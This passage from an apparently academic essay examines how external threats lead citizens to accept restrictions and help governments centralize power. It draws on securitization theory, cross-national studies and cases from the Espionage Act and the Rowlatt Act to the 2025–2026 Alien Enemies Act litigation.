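Secret measures reduce the enabling audience much further. In October 2001 Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court's warrant. The public learned of this only in December 2005. Until then, only a small number of officials, government lawyers, judges and briefed members of Congress could object. A defender of the theory could call this group the audience. That is more accurate than saying the public approved whatever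 followed when it accepted the emergency in general, because people cannot refuse a measure they do not know about. It also connects the theory to checks on force, since officials who choose a smaller audience limit how many people can refuse.

### Securitization without speeches

The French scholar Didier Bigo argues that the theory looks for securitization in the wrong place. In McDonald's summary, Bigo attributes much of it to the routine work of police, border officials and intelligence analysts, whom he calls "professional managers of unease". By deciding whom to watch and whom to stop, they help to establish who counts as dangerous, rather than just carrying out what politicians have announced. Baele and Thomson mention the linking of security databases to non-security ones. If officials begin checking visa applications against a list of terrorism suspects, they treat every applicant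 as a possible threat, even if no minister has given a speech about it.

Bigo's account helps explain why some agencies kept most of their budgets when the Cold War ended and their main enemy disappeared. It is less useful for the autumn of 2001, when Congress took six weeks to grant powers that years of routine work had not obtained. Security professionals still mattered then, since officials who already want a power can have the request ready when a crisis comes. Speeches and shocks seem to explain sudden grants of authority better than routine does, though routine explains more of the slow growth between them.

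### Whether securitization can be right

Copenhagen School scholars usually regarded securitization as a failure of ordinary politics because it limits debate. They preferred *desecuritization*, moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into normal political bargaining. For example, a government that had banned all trade with a rival as a matter of survival might go back to arguing about which goods to tax. The rival might still be dangerous, but opponents of the policy could question its cost without seeming to endanger the nation.

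This preference is hard to defend as a general rule. A country whose neighbour is about to invade may need to conscript people and black out its cities, and it could lose the war if it debates these measures for long. The political theorist Rita Floyd therefore proposed criteria in 2011 for when securitization is morally right. There must be an objective existential threat, the referent object must be morally legitimate, and the response must be appropriate to the threat. A regime that exists to persecute part of its population fails the second test even if a foreign army is about to overthrow it. Floyd later developed a fuller theory, modelled on the ethics of war, which adds criteria for whether the actor sincerely intends to protect the referent object and for when the exceptional measures have to end.

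In the American case, the strength of the argument depends heavily on the choice of referent object. Al-Qaeda threatened people's lives, but whether it threatened the existence of the United States is much more doubtful. Crawford and Lutz (2025), in *Long War & the Erosion of Democratic Culture*, argue that the attacks did not directly hurt American democracy, which suffered more from the fear and overreaction that followed. Bush's case can pass Floyd's first test if the referent object is the lives of possible victims. The case is weaker if the object is a whole way of life, yet that larger object supports much broader powers. Her third test would then have to be applied to each measure separately, since guarding airports and detaining people without charge are very different responses to the same danger.

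Floyd's criteria require a judgment that securitization theory leaves out by design. Stritzel explains that the theory examines what a claim about a threat does, not whether the claim is true. Researchers therefore do not need a government's secret intelligence to study how it won consent, but they cannot use the theory to tell a true warning from a fabricated one if the same audience accepts both. The theory also cannot establish why an actor made the claim, beyond repeating the reasons the actor gave. It can show that officials used a foreign threat to gain a power, but determining whether the threat was a pretext requires other evidence.

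### Whether threats change what people will accept

Researchers have used surveys to test whether people value liberty less when they feel threatened. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, compared attitudes towards freedom and order across countries. One of her measures of threat was the number of a state's land borders, which a government cannot exaggerate. She found strong effects in non-democracies and weak ones in democracies. She attributes the difference to political competition, which makes threats harder to inflate, and to citizens' stronger attachment to freedoms they already have. But borders also bring trade and migration, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of threat as an experiment could.

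*Perceived threats and the trade-off between security and human rights* describes an experiment in Georgia and Kazakhstan that compared external threats with internal ones. In Georgia, the more pluralistic of the two countries, external threats produced more support for security than internal ones did. In authoritarian Kazakhstan, the type of threat made no difference. These findings are compatible with Weeks's result, since Kazakhs may have reacted strongly to both types. But they suggest that political competition does not make a public immune to claims about a foreign enemy.

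After 2001, American opinion shifted towards tough measures. Crawford and Lutz cite the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay, who found that people with authoritarian attitudes changed little because they already favoured such measures. Less authoritarian people became more supportive, and at times a majority backed torture or warrantless wiretapping. Crawford and Lutz also report Michael Masterson's finding that support for greater executive power tends to shrink once a threat has passed.

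Much less is known about whether it matters who declares the threat. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) surveyed 3,281 American adults in October 2023. All read that a think tank considered the risk of conflict with China higher than at any time since the Cold War. The survey randomly described the think tank as non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning, then asked about six restrictions, each on a seven-point scale. Across the whole sample, the party label changed the average answer by at most about an eighth of a point, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

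When bin Oslan separated the respondents by party, a few differences did appear. After reading a non-partisan warning, Republicans were 0.64 points more willing than Democrats to back a politician who wanted to ban certain social media platforms. When the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank, the gap fell to about 0.2. Other answers did not fit the expectation that people defer to their own side. As bin Oslan acknowledges, a think tank may also be too weak a messenger, and a president might have had more effect.

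Because every group read about China, the experiment cannot show how much the threat itself changed people's views. Among those who read the non-partisan version, support for more frequent inspection of social media averaged 4.73, on the favourable side of the midpoint, while support for letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security averaged 3.32. People who accept more surveillance may still object to letting a president ignore the courts.

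The party proposing a measure may influence consent more than the messenger's party does. In *Security vs. civil liberties*, a 2022 German survey experiment on reactions to terrorism and surveillance, the terrorists' ideology played a minor role, but respondents' sympathy for the party proposing the policy mattered. Similarly, bin Oslan suggests, after the fact, that Americans may have been judging the restrictions by which party held the presidency. If so, some apparent consent to emergency measures is ordinary trust in one's own party.

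People may also give up liberties without any claim about national survival. In a 2012 article quoted by Washington Monthly, the political scientists Jeffery Mondak and Jon Hurwitz found Americans almost as willing to sacrifice civil liberties to fight crime as to fight terrorism. Fear of disease can have a large effect too. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, which surveyed people in several countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that a rise of one standard deviation in concern about health security made people more willing to give up liberties. The increase was roughly 72 to 92 per cent of the difference in willingness between the average Chinese and American citizen. This figure is for a disease and may not apply to military threats.

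Ukraine is a counterexample from a real war. The political scientists Alexseev and Dembitskyi found that public support for democracy rose there after Russia's intervention in 2014 and surged after the full invasion of 2022. They used national surveys of 2,199 people in 2017 and 1,800 in 2018, and interviewed the same 475 people before and after the 2022 invasion. Civic pride and the belief that the threat came from an authoritarian aggressor were among the strongest predictors of support for democracy. An enemy that stands for dictatorship may make people value their own freedoms more. But Ukrainians lived under martial law from the first day of the 2022 invasion, so a public can become more attached to democracy while its government holds exceptional powers.

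## The comparative evidence on external threat and central power

Political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to learn what a foreign threat does to a country's institutions, which opinion surveys such as the Ukrainian ones cannot show. Some count how many institutions can still block the leader, while others measure how officials treat citizens or whether soldiers obey civilians. These measures can move in different directions, which explains some of the disagreement among researchers.

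### Why threats to land matter most

In *Outside-In*, Gibler (2010) proposed that external threats centralize power in two steps. First, a serious threat gives opposition parties a strong reason to support the leader, even in non-democracies. A party that criticizes the government while a foreign army threatens a province risks looking disloyal. Second, the leader uses this support to reduce the number of *veto players*, the people or institutions whose agreement the government needs to change policy, for example by taking away an upper house's power to block laws. The opposition may resume criticizing the government once the danger passes, but the upper house stays weak, so the leader faces less resistance to later policies.

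Veto players are a broader category than checks on force, since a court that can strike down a pension law also counts. But a leader who has weakened the legislature in general will find it easier to use the army without its approval.

Gibler expects this to happen when another state challenges a country's homeland territory. His later book, *The Territorial Peace*, uses the example of Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have disputed since 1947. He points out that the land has few resources and offers neither side an overwhelming strategic advantage. The dispute matters to ordinary people because they fear invasion and occupation, and they look to their leader for protection. Defending land also takes many soldiers, which strengthens the leader at home. But the same public fear forces the leader to keep pursuing the dispute, so it tends to recur.

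In the 2010 article, Gibler measured centralization by the decline in the number of veto players. He reports evidence that territorial disputes differ fundamentally from other international conflicts in their effects on domestic politics. This difference may help explain why the United States did not become a garrison state, since the Soviet Union could destroy American cities but claimed no American land. Friedberg attributes the outcome to American beliefs and institutions.

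Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022), in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, asked whether the same pressure can bring down a democracy. They gave a territorial threat score to every democracy that bordered another state between 1946 and 2016. The score is continuous, so it can register danger that has not led to fighting. After allowing for other common causes of democratic collapse, they found that democracies failed at higher rates where neighbours posed a high threat to their territory. Part of their explanation, which echoes Madison's worry about standing armies, is that a threat on land leads a government to keep a large army, and that army adds to the leader's power at home.

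Democracies that face a territorial threat fail more often, but the threat is not enough by itself to end democracy. Gibler calls India a rare exception. India and Pakistan have been in the same territorial dispute since independence, but India has held competitive elections for most of that time, while Pakistan has often had governments backed by the army.

### What happens to citizens

A country can lose veto players without its officials starting to torture or kill people. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023) looked for that effect directly in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*. They argued that a foreign threat gives leaders political cover to attack their opponents, but also a reason to build a stronger state, which can pay its police properly, train them and punish those who abuse prisoners. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, for instance, Ukraine introduced a war tax and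 reformed its civil service. It also charged a pro-Russian politician, Viktor Medvedchuk, with treason.

Since nobody can observe the level of threat itself, Artabe and colleagues estimated it from six signs that researchers can observe:

- whether the country has a rival state;
- whether another state claims its territory;
- whether it lies between two rivals, as a buffer;
- how much its non-allied neighbours spend on their armed forces, as a share of their economies;
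- how many borders it has;
- how many years have passed since another state last targeted it in a military dispute.

Their statistical model combines the signs into a single score, giving more weight to those that tend to occur together. Territorial claims contributed most, followed by rivalry and buffer status. A one-point rise in the score increased the odds that another state would target the country by 526 per cent. This check is less independent than it seems, because the score is itself based partly on when the country was last targeted.

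The main analysis covers countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, from 1980 to 2016. It compares each country with its own average over time, so lasting differences in history or culture do not distort the result. The measure of abuse combines several datasets on political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings by the state. State capacity here means a government's ability to raise revenue.

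A one-point rise in threat went with a rise of 0.147 in state capacity, and each point of capacity went with a fall of 0.134 in abuse, giving an indirect effect of about −0.020. The direct effect of threat on abuse was +0.311, so the gain in state capacity offset only about 6 per cent of the harm. A rise of one standard deviation in threat directly increased abuse by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, which is modest for any one country but consistent across several measures of abuse.

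The appendix to *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* contains some results that complicate its main findings. In OECD countries, threat again went with more abuse, but it had no clear effect on capacity, and higher capacity went with more abuse rather than less. In the wider sample, the effect of threat was strongest in the most authoritarian countries, weaker in mixed regimes and strong again in the most democratic ones, a pattern Artabe and colleagues call surprising and puzzling. When they used an older measure, which estimates a state's risk of a deadly dispute regardless of which side starts it, they found no relationship between threat and either capacity or abuse. They have a good reason to prefer their own measure, since a government preparing to be attacked may behave differently from one planning an attack, but the finding depends on accepting their definition of threat.

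Some dictators may not respond to a foreign threat by building a stronger state. In *Danger all Along*, a working paper on autocracies between 1960 and 2009, Åsblad (2022) found that autocracies with power-sharing institutions, such as a politburo that makes real decisions, responded to military build-ups nearby with more ambitious state-building. A dictator who shares no power has more to fear from his own circle. Åsblad cites research showing that regime insiders were behind more than two-thirds of the cases in which a dictator lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Such a ruler prefers loyal officials to competent ones, and his allies resist a stronger state because he might use it against them.

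The dictators who had to share decisions did more to strengthen the state. This weakens the argument, often made by leaders, that power must be centralized because a dangerous neighbour leaves no time for shared decisions. However, Åsblad measures institution-building over years, which does not show that a committee would respond better to an invasion on the day it happened.

### How a foreign enemy can protect a dictator

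Gibler's theory depends on people supporting the leader against a foreign enemy. *Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson, 2020) uses a three-player mathematical model to show that such an enemy can help a dictator even if nobody supports him.

1. The leader chooses how much to spend on domestic security. Spending more makes a challenge less likely to succeed and also reduces the harm his country does to the foreign power, but it makes holding office less rewarding.
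2. The opposition, which knows its own strength, decides whether to pay the cost of challenging him.
3. The foreign power sees who rules and decides whether to pay the cost of removing that ruler.

The foreign power suffers harm *d* only under a *misaligned* ruler, meaning one whose interests conflict with its own. Suppose the leader and the opposition are both misaligned. If the foreign power intervenes at cost *k* to remove the leader, the opposition takes over with probability *q*. Otherwise someone else takes over, who is aligned with probability *p*. Removing the leader therefore reduces the expected harm by *p*(1 − *q*)*d*. If the opposition has already won, removing it reduces the expected harm by *pd*, which is more because the intervention can no longer bring the opposition to power.

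The foreign threat protects the leader when the cost of intervention lies between these two amounts:

*p*(1 − *q*)*d* ≤ *k* < *pd*

The foreign power then tolerates the leader but would remove the opposition if it took office. For example, let the harm be 100, the cost 40, *q* 0.4 and *p* 0.5. Removing the leader would save 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, which is less than the cost, while removing a victorious opposition would save 50, which is more. Now suppose the opposition has a 60 per cent chance of beating the leader, values office at 50 and would have to spend 10 to challenge him. Without a foreign power, it expects to gain 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, so it challenges. With a foreign power, it would be removed as soon as it won and would lose the 10 it had spent, so it does not challenge.

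The leader can then spend less on security. In the example, he could let the harm to the foreign power rise to about 133 before removing him became worth 40.

Suppose instead that the opposition is aligned, meaning that the foreign power would welcome it. With the same numbers, removing the leader would end the harm with probability 0.7 and save 70. To avoid intervention, the leader has to increase domestic security until the harm falls to about 57. The added security also makes him harder to overthrow from within. Di Lonardo and colleagues conclude that foreign threats make an autocrat more likely to keep power whether or not the opposition is aligned.

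Bocconi University's *when superpower barks dictators bite* finds that autocrats have a reason to encourage hostile views among influential people at home, since a more objectionable opposition makes foreign powers hesitate. The paper suggests that this could explain why Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, concentrated his attacks on the opposition groups most acceptable to the West rather than on the jihadist group ISIS. He may have had other reasons, such as some groups being closer to territory he needed, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't confirm it.

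The protection is weaker if intervention can fail, a case Di Lonardo and colleagues cover in a supplement. If intervention fails one time in ten and the opposition values office at 200 instead of 50, its chance of winning and then surviving the intervention is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. A challenge is then worth 12 on average to the opposition, slightly more than the 10 it gives up by mounting one, so an opposition that values office this highly may take the risk.

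### Soldiers who obey and leaders without checks

Lasswell expected soldiers to gain more from foreign threats than civilian leaders do. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Desch (1999) argued the opposite, that civilians find armies easiest to control when the main danger is abroad. He judges control by who prevails when civilian leaders and officers want different things.

Desch argues that a foreign enemy tends to unite civilian politicians and bring leaders with defence experience into office. It also gives officers an external task to prepare for and makes them more likely to agree with civilians about the world. An internal threat divides civilians and may tempt rival factions to seek the army's help. If it threatens the army itself, officers unite to protect it and may take over the government. Desch sorted 23 cases by these two kinds of threat.

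| | High foreign threat | Low foreign threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Low internal threat** | Good control: the United States in 1948–89, the Soviet Union in 1955–86 | Mixed control: the United States and Russia after the Cold War |
| **High internal threat** | Poor control: Germany in the First World War, France during the Algerian war | Worst control: Argentina, Brazil and Chile during their periods of military rule |

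Desch makes firm predictions only where either the foreign or the internal threat is high and the other is low. Where both are high or both are low, he thinks much depends on military doctrine, meaning an army's ideas about whom it should fight and how. This makes his theory harder to refute in those cases. The two threats can also be hard to separate when both are high, because a long foreign war can cause unrest at home. If the war caused unrest in Germany after 1914, the foreign threat was partly to blame for the generals' growing power, though Desch's scheme attributes that growth to the internal threat.

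*External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, a larger comparison, provides contrary evidence. It links lasting territorial threats to collegial military rule, in which a group of officers governs together. The longer a country faces such threats, the more political influence its army has. These findings may differ from Desch's partly because the kinds of threat differ. The United States accounts for two of his six cases of good control, and no neighbour was claiming its land. In a country such as Pakistan, the enemy is next door and the army has a constant claim on money and men.

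Even where Desch is right, civilian control of the military does not protect citizens from their civilian rulers. The Soviet Union between 1955 and 1986 is among his best cases, although its people could not vote their rulers out. Desch also accepts that an assertive legislature is an important check on executive power, but writes that it probably weakens civilian control by diluting the executive's authority. Removing that check could therefore count as an improvement by his measure.

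A foreign threat can make an army more obedient and also leave fewer people able to stop the person who commands it. Suppose a president sends troops into a city over the objections of both the legislature and the generals. By Desch's test, this is a success for civilian control, while Gibler would record the loss of a veto player, and both would be correct.

An army trained to fight abroad might be poorly suited to use at home. Desch quotes the sociologist Stanislaw Andreski, who argued that armies lose skill at one task as they practise the other. But a government can use police or a security service against its citizens while its army guards the border, and Artabe and colleagues do not distinguish between these forces in their figures on abuse.

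### When rulers need their citizens

A government fighting a large war needs people to serve and pay taxes, which gives them bargaining power. In Britain, after years of mass war, a 1918 act extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. It explicitly linked rights to service by letting men who had served vote from the age of 19 and barring many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 nationwide in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that people old enough to be conscripted were old enough to vote.

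War was one cause among others in both countries. British women had campaigned for the vote for decades, and many of the younger women who made shells during the war were still denied it in 1918. But the need for soldiers and workers made the campaigners' demand harder to refuse.

Taxes can have a similar effect. Artabe and colleagues expected stronger states to treat citizens better, partly because research suggests that leaders who depend on tax revenue are less likely to repress taxpayers, but the effect they found was small. A ruler who can borrow abroad or sell oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers.

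Andreski added that an army becomes less dependable for repression when it takes in much of the population and has recently fought hard. The German historian Gerhard Ritter, quoted by Desch, went further and claimed that a nation whose whole population shares in a war "simply cannot be governed by authoritarian methods". Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union disprove this claim as stated, since both fought the Second World War under dictatorships. Mass war seems to widen rights mainly where people can already organize and make demands.

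The bargain also excludes anyone the government suspects of sympathy with the enemy. Artabe and colleagues note that American officials began planning internment camps for people of Japanese descent as early as 1936, five years before Japan attacked. The majority can therefore gain rights in a war while a minority loses nearly all of its own. *America's Liberal Illiberalism* (Desch 2008) cites newer work, summarized by the sociologist Paul Starr, that disputes the usual view that war reduces liberty. These opposing views are easier to reconcile when historians consider the majority's liberty separately from that of minorities.

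### Whether the threat comes first

In all these comparisons, causation could run the other way. Dictators may start more territorial disputes, or frighten their neighbours into arming. *Why don't democracies fight each other?* shows that democracies generally do not have territorial disputes or the claims that lead to them. That could mean secure borders allow democracy to develop, as Gibler thinks, or that democracies are better at settling borders.

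Gibler and Tir (2010) acknowledge in *Settled Borders and Regime Type* that earlier researchers mostly failed to show that peace leads to democracy. They suspected that these studies had treated any absence of fighting as peace, although two armies can face each other across a quiet border for decades. They therefore looked at cases in which one state peacefully transferred land to another, a sacrifice that suggests both sides now accept the border. In *Rethinking Kantian Peace*, Tir and Gibler describe demilitarization and democratization as consequences of removing an external threat this way. In *Territorial Peace and Democratic Clustering*, they use the same idea to explain why democracies tend to appear near one another, since settling a border reduces the threat to both states.

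The order of events supports Gibler's view but does not prove it. A government willing to give up land may already be planning to cut its army and loosen its rule, in which case the transfer is an early sign of reform rather than its cause.

Artabe and colleagues must make a similar assumption for their calculation, that a state's capacity does not affect the threat it faces. They admit this is a strong assumption but defend it by arguing that threats mostly arise from the interests and resources of other states. This is plausible for a small country beside an expanding empire, but less so for a leader who provokes a neighbour because a crisis would be useful. If the neighbour attacks, the data will show that another state targeted his country, but not that he wanted the attack.

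Something other than foreign threat may produce the restrictions. In his 2008 article, Desch argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 could not explain America's illiberal policies, because such policies had appeared earlier and had support across the political spectrum. He blamed a liberal tradition of treating opponents of liberal values as intolerable, and thought it had become more dangerous once the United States had no strong rival to restrain it. A long-standing tradition may have shaped the response to the attacks, but it cannot explain the timing of the Patriot Act.

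Measuring threat is at least as hard as establishing its effects. Gibler points out that counting wars is too crude because a government may centralize power years before it expects to fight. Counting interventions can also mislead. In the main model by Di Lonardo and colleagues, the foreign power never intervenes because the leader and the opposition have both adjusted their behaviour to avoid it, so a researcher who counted interventions might conclude that the foreign power had made no difference.

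Using several measures of threat avoids only some of these problems. Weeks, for example, used the number of land borders as a measure, but when Artabe and colleagues tested it by itself, more borders were associated with less abuse. This result may mean little, because the method relies on change over time and a country's borders rarely change.

A more serious gap is that the threat score used by Artabe and colleagues does not capture threats that governments exaggerate or invent. It is based on claims, rivalries, neighbours' spending and past disputes, but not on what leaders tell their own people. If a government made up an invasion plot and arrested its opponents, the data would show low threat and high abuse, and the case would count as evidence against the idea that foreign threats lead to repression. Other researchers have begun to estimate threat from written texts, which may come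 closer to how people perceive it, though Artabe and colleagues note that this work has so far covered only the United States.

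## How wartime powers are turned on citizens and kept

Statutes and court records show what danger a government claimed, what power it obtained and whom it used that power against, all of which cross-country threat scores leave out. An emergency power is often only a few sentences of law, so how far it reaches depends heavily on how loosely legislators worded it.

### The five parts of an emergency power

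If a country at war lets its interior minister detain enemy agents without trial, how far that power can spread depends on five parts of the law.

- *What triggers it.* If the power exists only in a declared war, the minister can't use it against a peacetime strike. If "hostile acts" are enough, he can argue that the strike is one.
- *Who declares it.* A legislature has to be persuaded. If the minister makes the declaration himself, the person who wants the power also decides whether the conditions for it exist.
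- *Whom it reaches.* A court can test whether someone is in the enemy's pay. "Persons assisting the enemy" might include an editor who criticizes the generals.
- *How long it lasts.* A power that ends with "the war" can outlast the fighting by years, because a war ends in law only when a government signs or declares something.
- *Who reviews it.* Judges can correct an abuse only if the detainee reaches them in time and they are willing to examine the minister's facts.

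A strict provision in a law can make up for a loose one. Vague wording, for example, does less harm if the law expires after three months. But narrowly defining the event that triggers the powers achieves little if no court will check the minister's claim that it has occurred. The following three laws each had different loose provisions.

| | Espionage Act (US, 1917) | Defence of India Act (1915) | Alien Enemies Act (US, 1798) |
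|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The country is at war | The First World War | Declared war, or an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government |
| **Who declares it** | Congress, by declaring war | The colonial government | The president, by proclamation |
| **Whom it reaches** | Anyone who obstructs recruiting or causes disloyalty in the forces | Anyone officials suspect of endangering public safety | Citizens of the hostile nation aged 14 or over who are not naturalized |
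| **Duration** | No expiry date | The war and six months after | No expiry date |
| **Review** | Ordinary courts and juries | Special tribunals without appeal; for detention, officials alone | Courts, to a disputed extent |

### Opposing the war as obstructing it

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after declaring war on Germany. German sabotage was a real danger, since agents had blown up a munitions depot in New York harbour the year before. Congress tried to leave some room for dissent by refusing President Wilson the power to censor the press.

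One section of the Espionage Act of 1917 applied only in wartime, but it punished anyone who wilfully obstructed recruiting or caused disloyalty in the armed forces with up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors argued that criticism of the war did both, because it might discourage young men from enlisting. In July 1917 a federal judge, Learned Hand, read the act as covering only speech that directly urged people to break the law. An appeals court reversed him that November, and most judges let juries convict speakers whose words would probably tend to obstruct recruiting or cause disloyalty.

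Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a Socialist, spoke in Canton, Ohio, in June 1918. He praised comrades jailed for opposing conscription and told his listeners they were fit for something better than "slavery and cannon fodder". He did not explicitly tell anyone to refuse service. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in March 1919, four months after the fighting stopped. Debs ran for president from prison in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes. President Harding released him at the end of 1921.

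In *Perilous Times* (2004), the legal historian Geoffrey Stone counts more than 2,000 prosecutions of dissenters. Some came under a 1918 amendment, usually called the Sedition Act, that made it a crime to use "disloyal" or "abusive" language about the government or the flag. Congress repealed the amendment after the war but kept the section prosecutors had used against Debs, which applies again whenever the country is at war. A speech like his would be safe today mainly because the Supreme Court changed its reading of the First Amendment, above all in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects advocacy unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

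### Wartime detention without the war

The colonial government of India also faced a real threat. In early 1915 the Ghadar movement, founded by Indian emigrants in North America, planned a mutiny in the Indian army, and revolutionaries sought German weapons. The Defence of India Act let the government make rules for public safety, under which officials could confine people without trial if they suspected them of endangering it. The same officials wrote the rules, chose the detainees and decided when to release them.

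In June 1917 the Madras government used these powers to intern Annie Besant, who was campaigning openly for Indian self-government and had no part in the revolutionary plots. Public protest led to her release in September.

The act was due to expire six months after the war, and officials wanted to keep the power to detain. A committee under the British judge Sidney Rowlatt credited the wartime measures with reducing revolutionary crime and recommended keeping similar ones. The Rowlatt Act of March 1919 followed these recommendations and allowed trial without a jury and detention without trial. A panel reviewed detentions in private, and detainees had no right to a lawyer. The government could now invoke these powers on its own finding that revolutionary movements were active in an area, with no need for a foreign enemy.

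An expiry date is a check only if the body that has to renew the power can refuse. The expiry date forced the government to ask again, but British officials held the majority in the legislative council and passed the act over the objections of the Indian members.

Mohandas Gandhi led a national protest against the Rowlatt Act. At Amritsar in April 1919, soldiers fired on an unarmed crowd and killed at least 379 people by the official count. The government repealed the act in 1922, then brought back detention without trial in Bengal by ordinance in 1924.

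### The Alien Enemies Act in peacetime

Congress passed the Alien Enemies Act in 1798, when it expected war with France. Once the president proclaims a qualifying event, he can detain and remove the hostile nation's citizens without showing that they did anything wrong. According to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*, presidents before 2025 had used the act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. The power can outlast the fighting. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government remove a German three years after Germany surrendered, because the president and Congress had not yet declared the war over.

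On 14 March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act against Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. According to the federal appeals court opinion *W.M.M. v. Trump* (Elrod, 2026), he declared that Venezuelan authorities had ceded so much territory to the gang that the result was "a hybrid criminal state", which was invading the United States. He said the gang was waging "irregular warfare" by means including mass illegal migration and drug trafficking, partly at the direction of the Venezuelan government. The order covered Venezuelan members of the gang aged 14 or over who were neither naturalized nor lawful permanent residents.

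The government also argued that judges should not second-guess these findings. A White House spokeswoman said that authority over such operations "rests solely with the President", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Suffers New Setback on Use of Wartime Deportation Law*. Judge James Ho also defended this view in a separate opinion that agreed with Elrod's result. He argued that foreign governments have used illegal migration as a weapon, and that because courts must defer when a president declares an invasion at the border, they must also defer on the narrower claim about one gang.

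The challengers, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), replied that the act requires a declared war or an actual invasion, and denied that they belonged to the class of people it covers. The government had compared the gang to a privateer, a private ship licensed to fight for a state. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group supporting the challengers, answered that the gang had no such licence, and that even if it had been acting for Venezuela, the president could have invoked the act only against Venezuela.

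Tren de Aragua exists and commits serious crimes. The dispute is over whether a criminal gang can be treated as an invading state, and who checks that an individual belongs to the gang. The law professor Vladeck writes in *The end of the alien enemies* that the administration's own intelligence agencies rejected the factual basis for the proclamation. CBS News reported that many of the men sent to a prison in El Salvador had no criminal record. They could still have belonged to the gang, but the accusation would have to rest on other evidence, which they had no chance to contest before they were sent away.

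The litigation began on 15 March 2025, when Judge James Boasberg in Washington temporarily barred removals under the act and told the government to turn back planes already in the air. Two planeloads of men went on to El Salvador. The government denies that it disobeyed him.

On 7 April the Supreme Court voted five to four to lift Boasberg's orders. Kruzel and Chung (2025), in *US Supreme Court lets Trump pursue deportations under 1798 law, with limits*, report that the majority required detainees to bring habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to decide whether a detention is lawful, in the district where the government held them. It also required the government to give them notice in time to do so. The majority did not rule on whether the proclamation was valid. Justice Kavanaugh stressed that all nine justices agreed "that judicial review is available", according to MS NOW's *Supreme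 Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*.

The act does not cover citizens, but that requirement matters for them too, because a citizen seized by mistake needs a hearing to prove citizenship. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that if the government could remove people before any hearing, it could do the same to Americans.

Twelve days later, shortly before one in the morning, the Court barred the government from removing detainees in northern Texas who seemed about to be deported without proper notice. It confirmed the ban in May and held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough. Lower courts "almost uniformly rejected" the proclamation, according to the ABA Journal. One exception was Judge Stephanie Haines in Pennsylvania, who held in May that the president could use the act against the gang but had to give detainees 21 days'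 notice.

The most important ruling on whether the conditions for invoking the Alien Enemies Act had been met came on 2 September 2025, from three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) reports that the panel found no declared war, invasion or predatory incursion, even on the government's own facts. Judge Leslie Southwick, writing for the majority, held that encouraging gang members to migrate and commit crimes was not the kind of military conflict Congress had in mind in 1798. The panel accepted the government's notice procedure, however. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, calling the decision "contrary to more than 200 years of precedent", according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court rules Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act*.

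The ruling stood for only four weeks before the full Fifth Circuit cancelled it on 30 September by agreeing to rehear the case. On 13 August 2026 the full court dismissed the appeal as moot. Elrod explains that the government had by then removed all three named challengers under ordinary immigration law, as the Supreme Court had expressly allowed, so the court could no longer give them any relief.

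Vladeck thinks the government deliberately avoided a ruling it expected to lose. His main evidence is that it asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case instead of going straight to the Supreme Court, even though courts were blocking removals under the act in the meantime. *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026), an article from a partisan website, quotes a Justice Department motion of 9 November abandoning its appeal against a similar order in the Los Angeles area. This fits Vladeck's reading, but the government might instead have found ordinary immigration law quicker and had no more use for the act.

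According to Vladeck, there is no public sign that the government has removed anyone under the Alien Enemies Act since 15 March 2025. More than 250 of the men sent to El Salvador went to Venezuela under a July 2025 deal. But no court has issued a binding ruling that the proclamation invoking the act was unlawful, so this president or a later one could try the same theory again.

Two related disputes remain open. In April 2026 an appeals panel ordered Boasberg to end his inquiry into whether officials had committed contempt of court over the flights. Boston 25 News reports in *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* that the full court heard the matter on 29 September and often sounded sceptical of the government. Eakin (2026) reports in *Justices To Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* that on 13 November the Supreme Court agreed to review a separate proclamation, which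 declares an invasion to block asylum claims at the border. That case could show how far judges will defer when a president declares an invasion, though it concerns different laws.

### Whether powers shrink back

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why crisis powers survive. He studied the United States through the two world wars and the Depression. He argued that government expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis, a pattern known as the *ratchet*. Higgs cared less about budgets than about the range of decisions a government claims the authority to make.

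Three mechanisms could keep wartime powers in place after a war ends. New agencies acquire staff and clients who want them to continue. Precedents give later officials a legal argument and a model to copy. In March 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 to stop commerce with Germany. People who have lived under a new power without obvious harm also find it less alarming the next time. Higgs gave particular weight to this change in beliefs.

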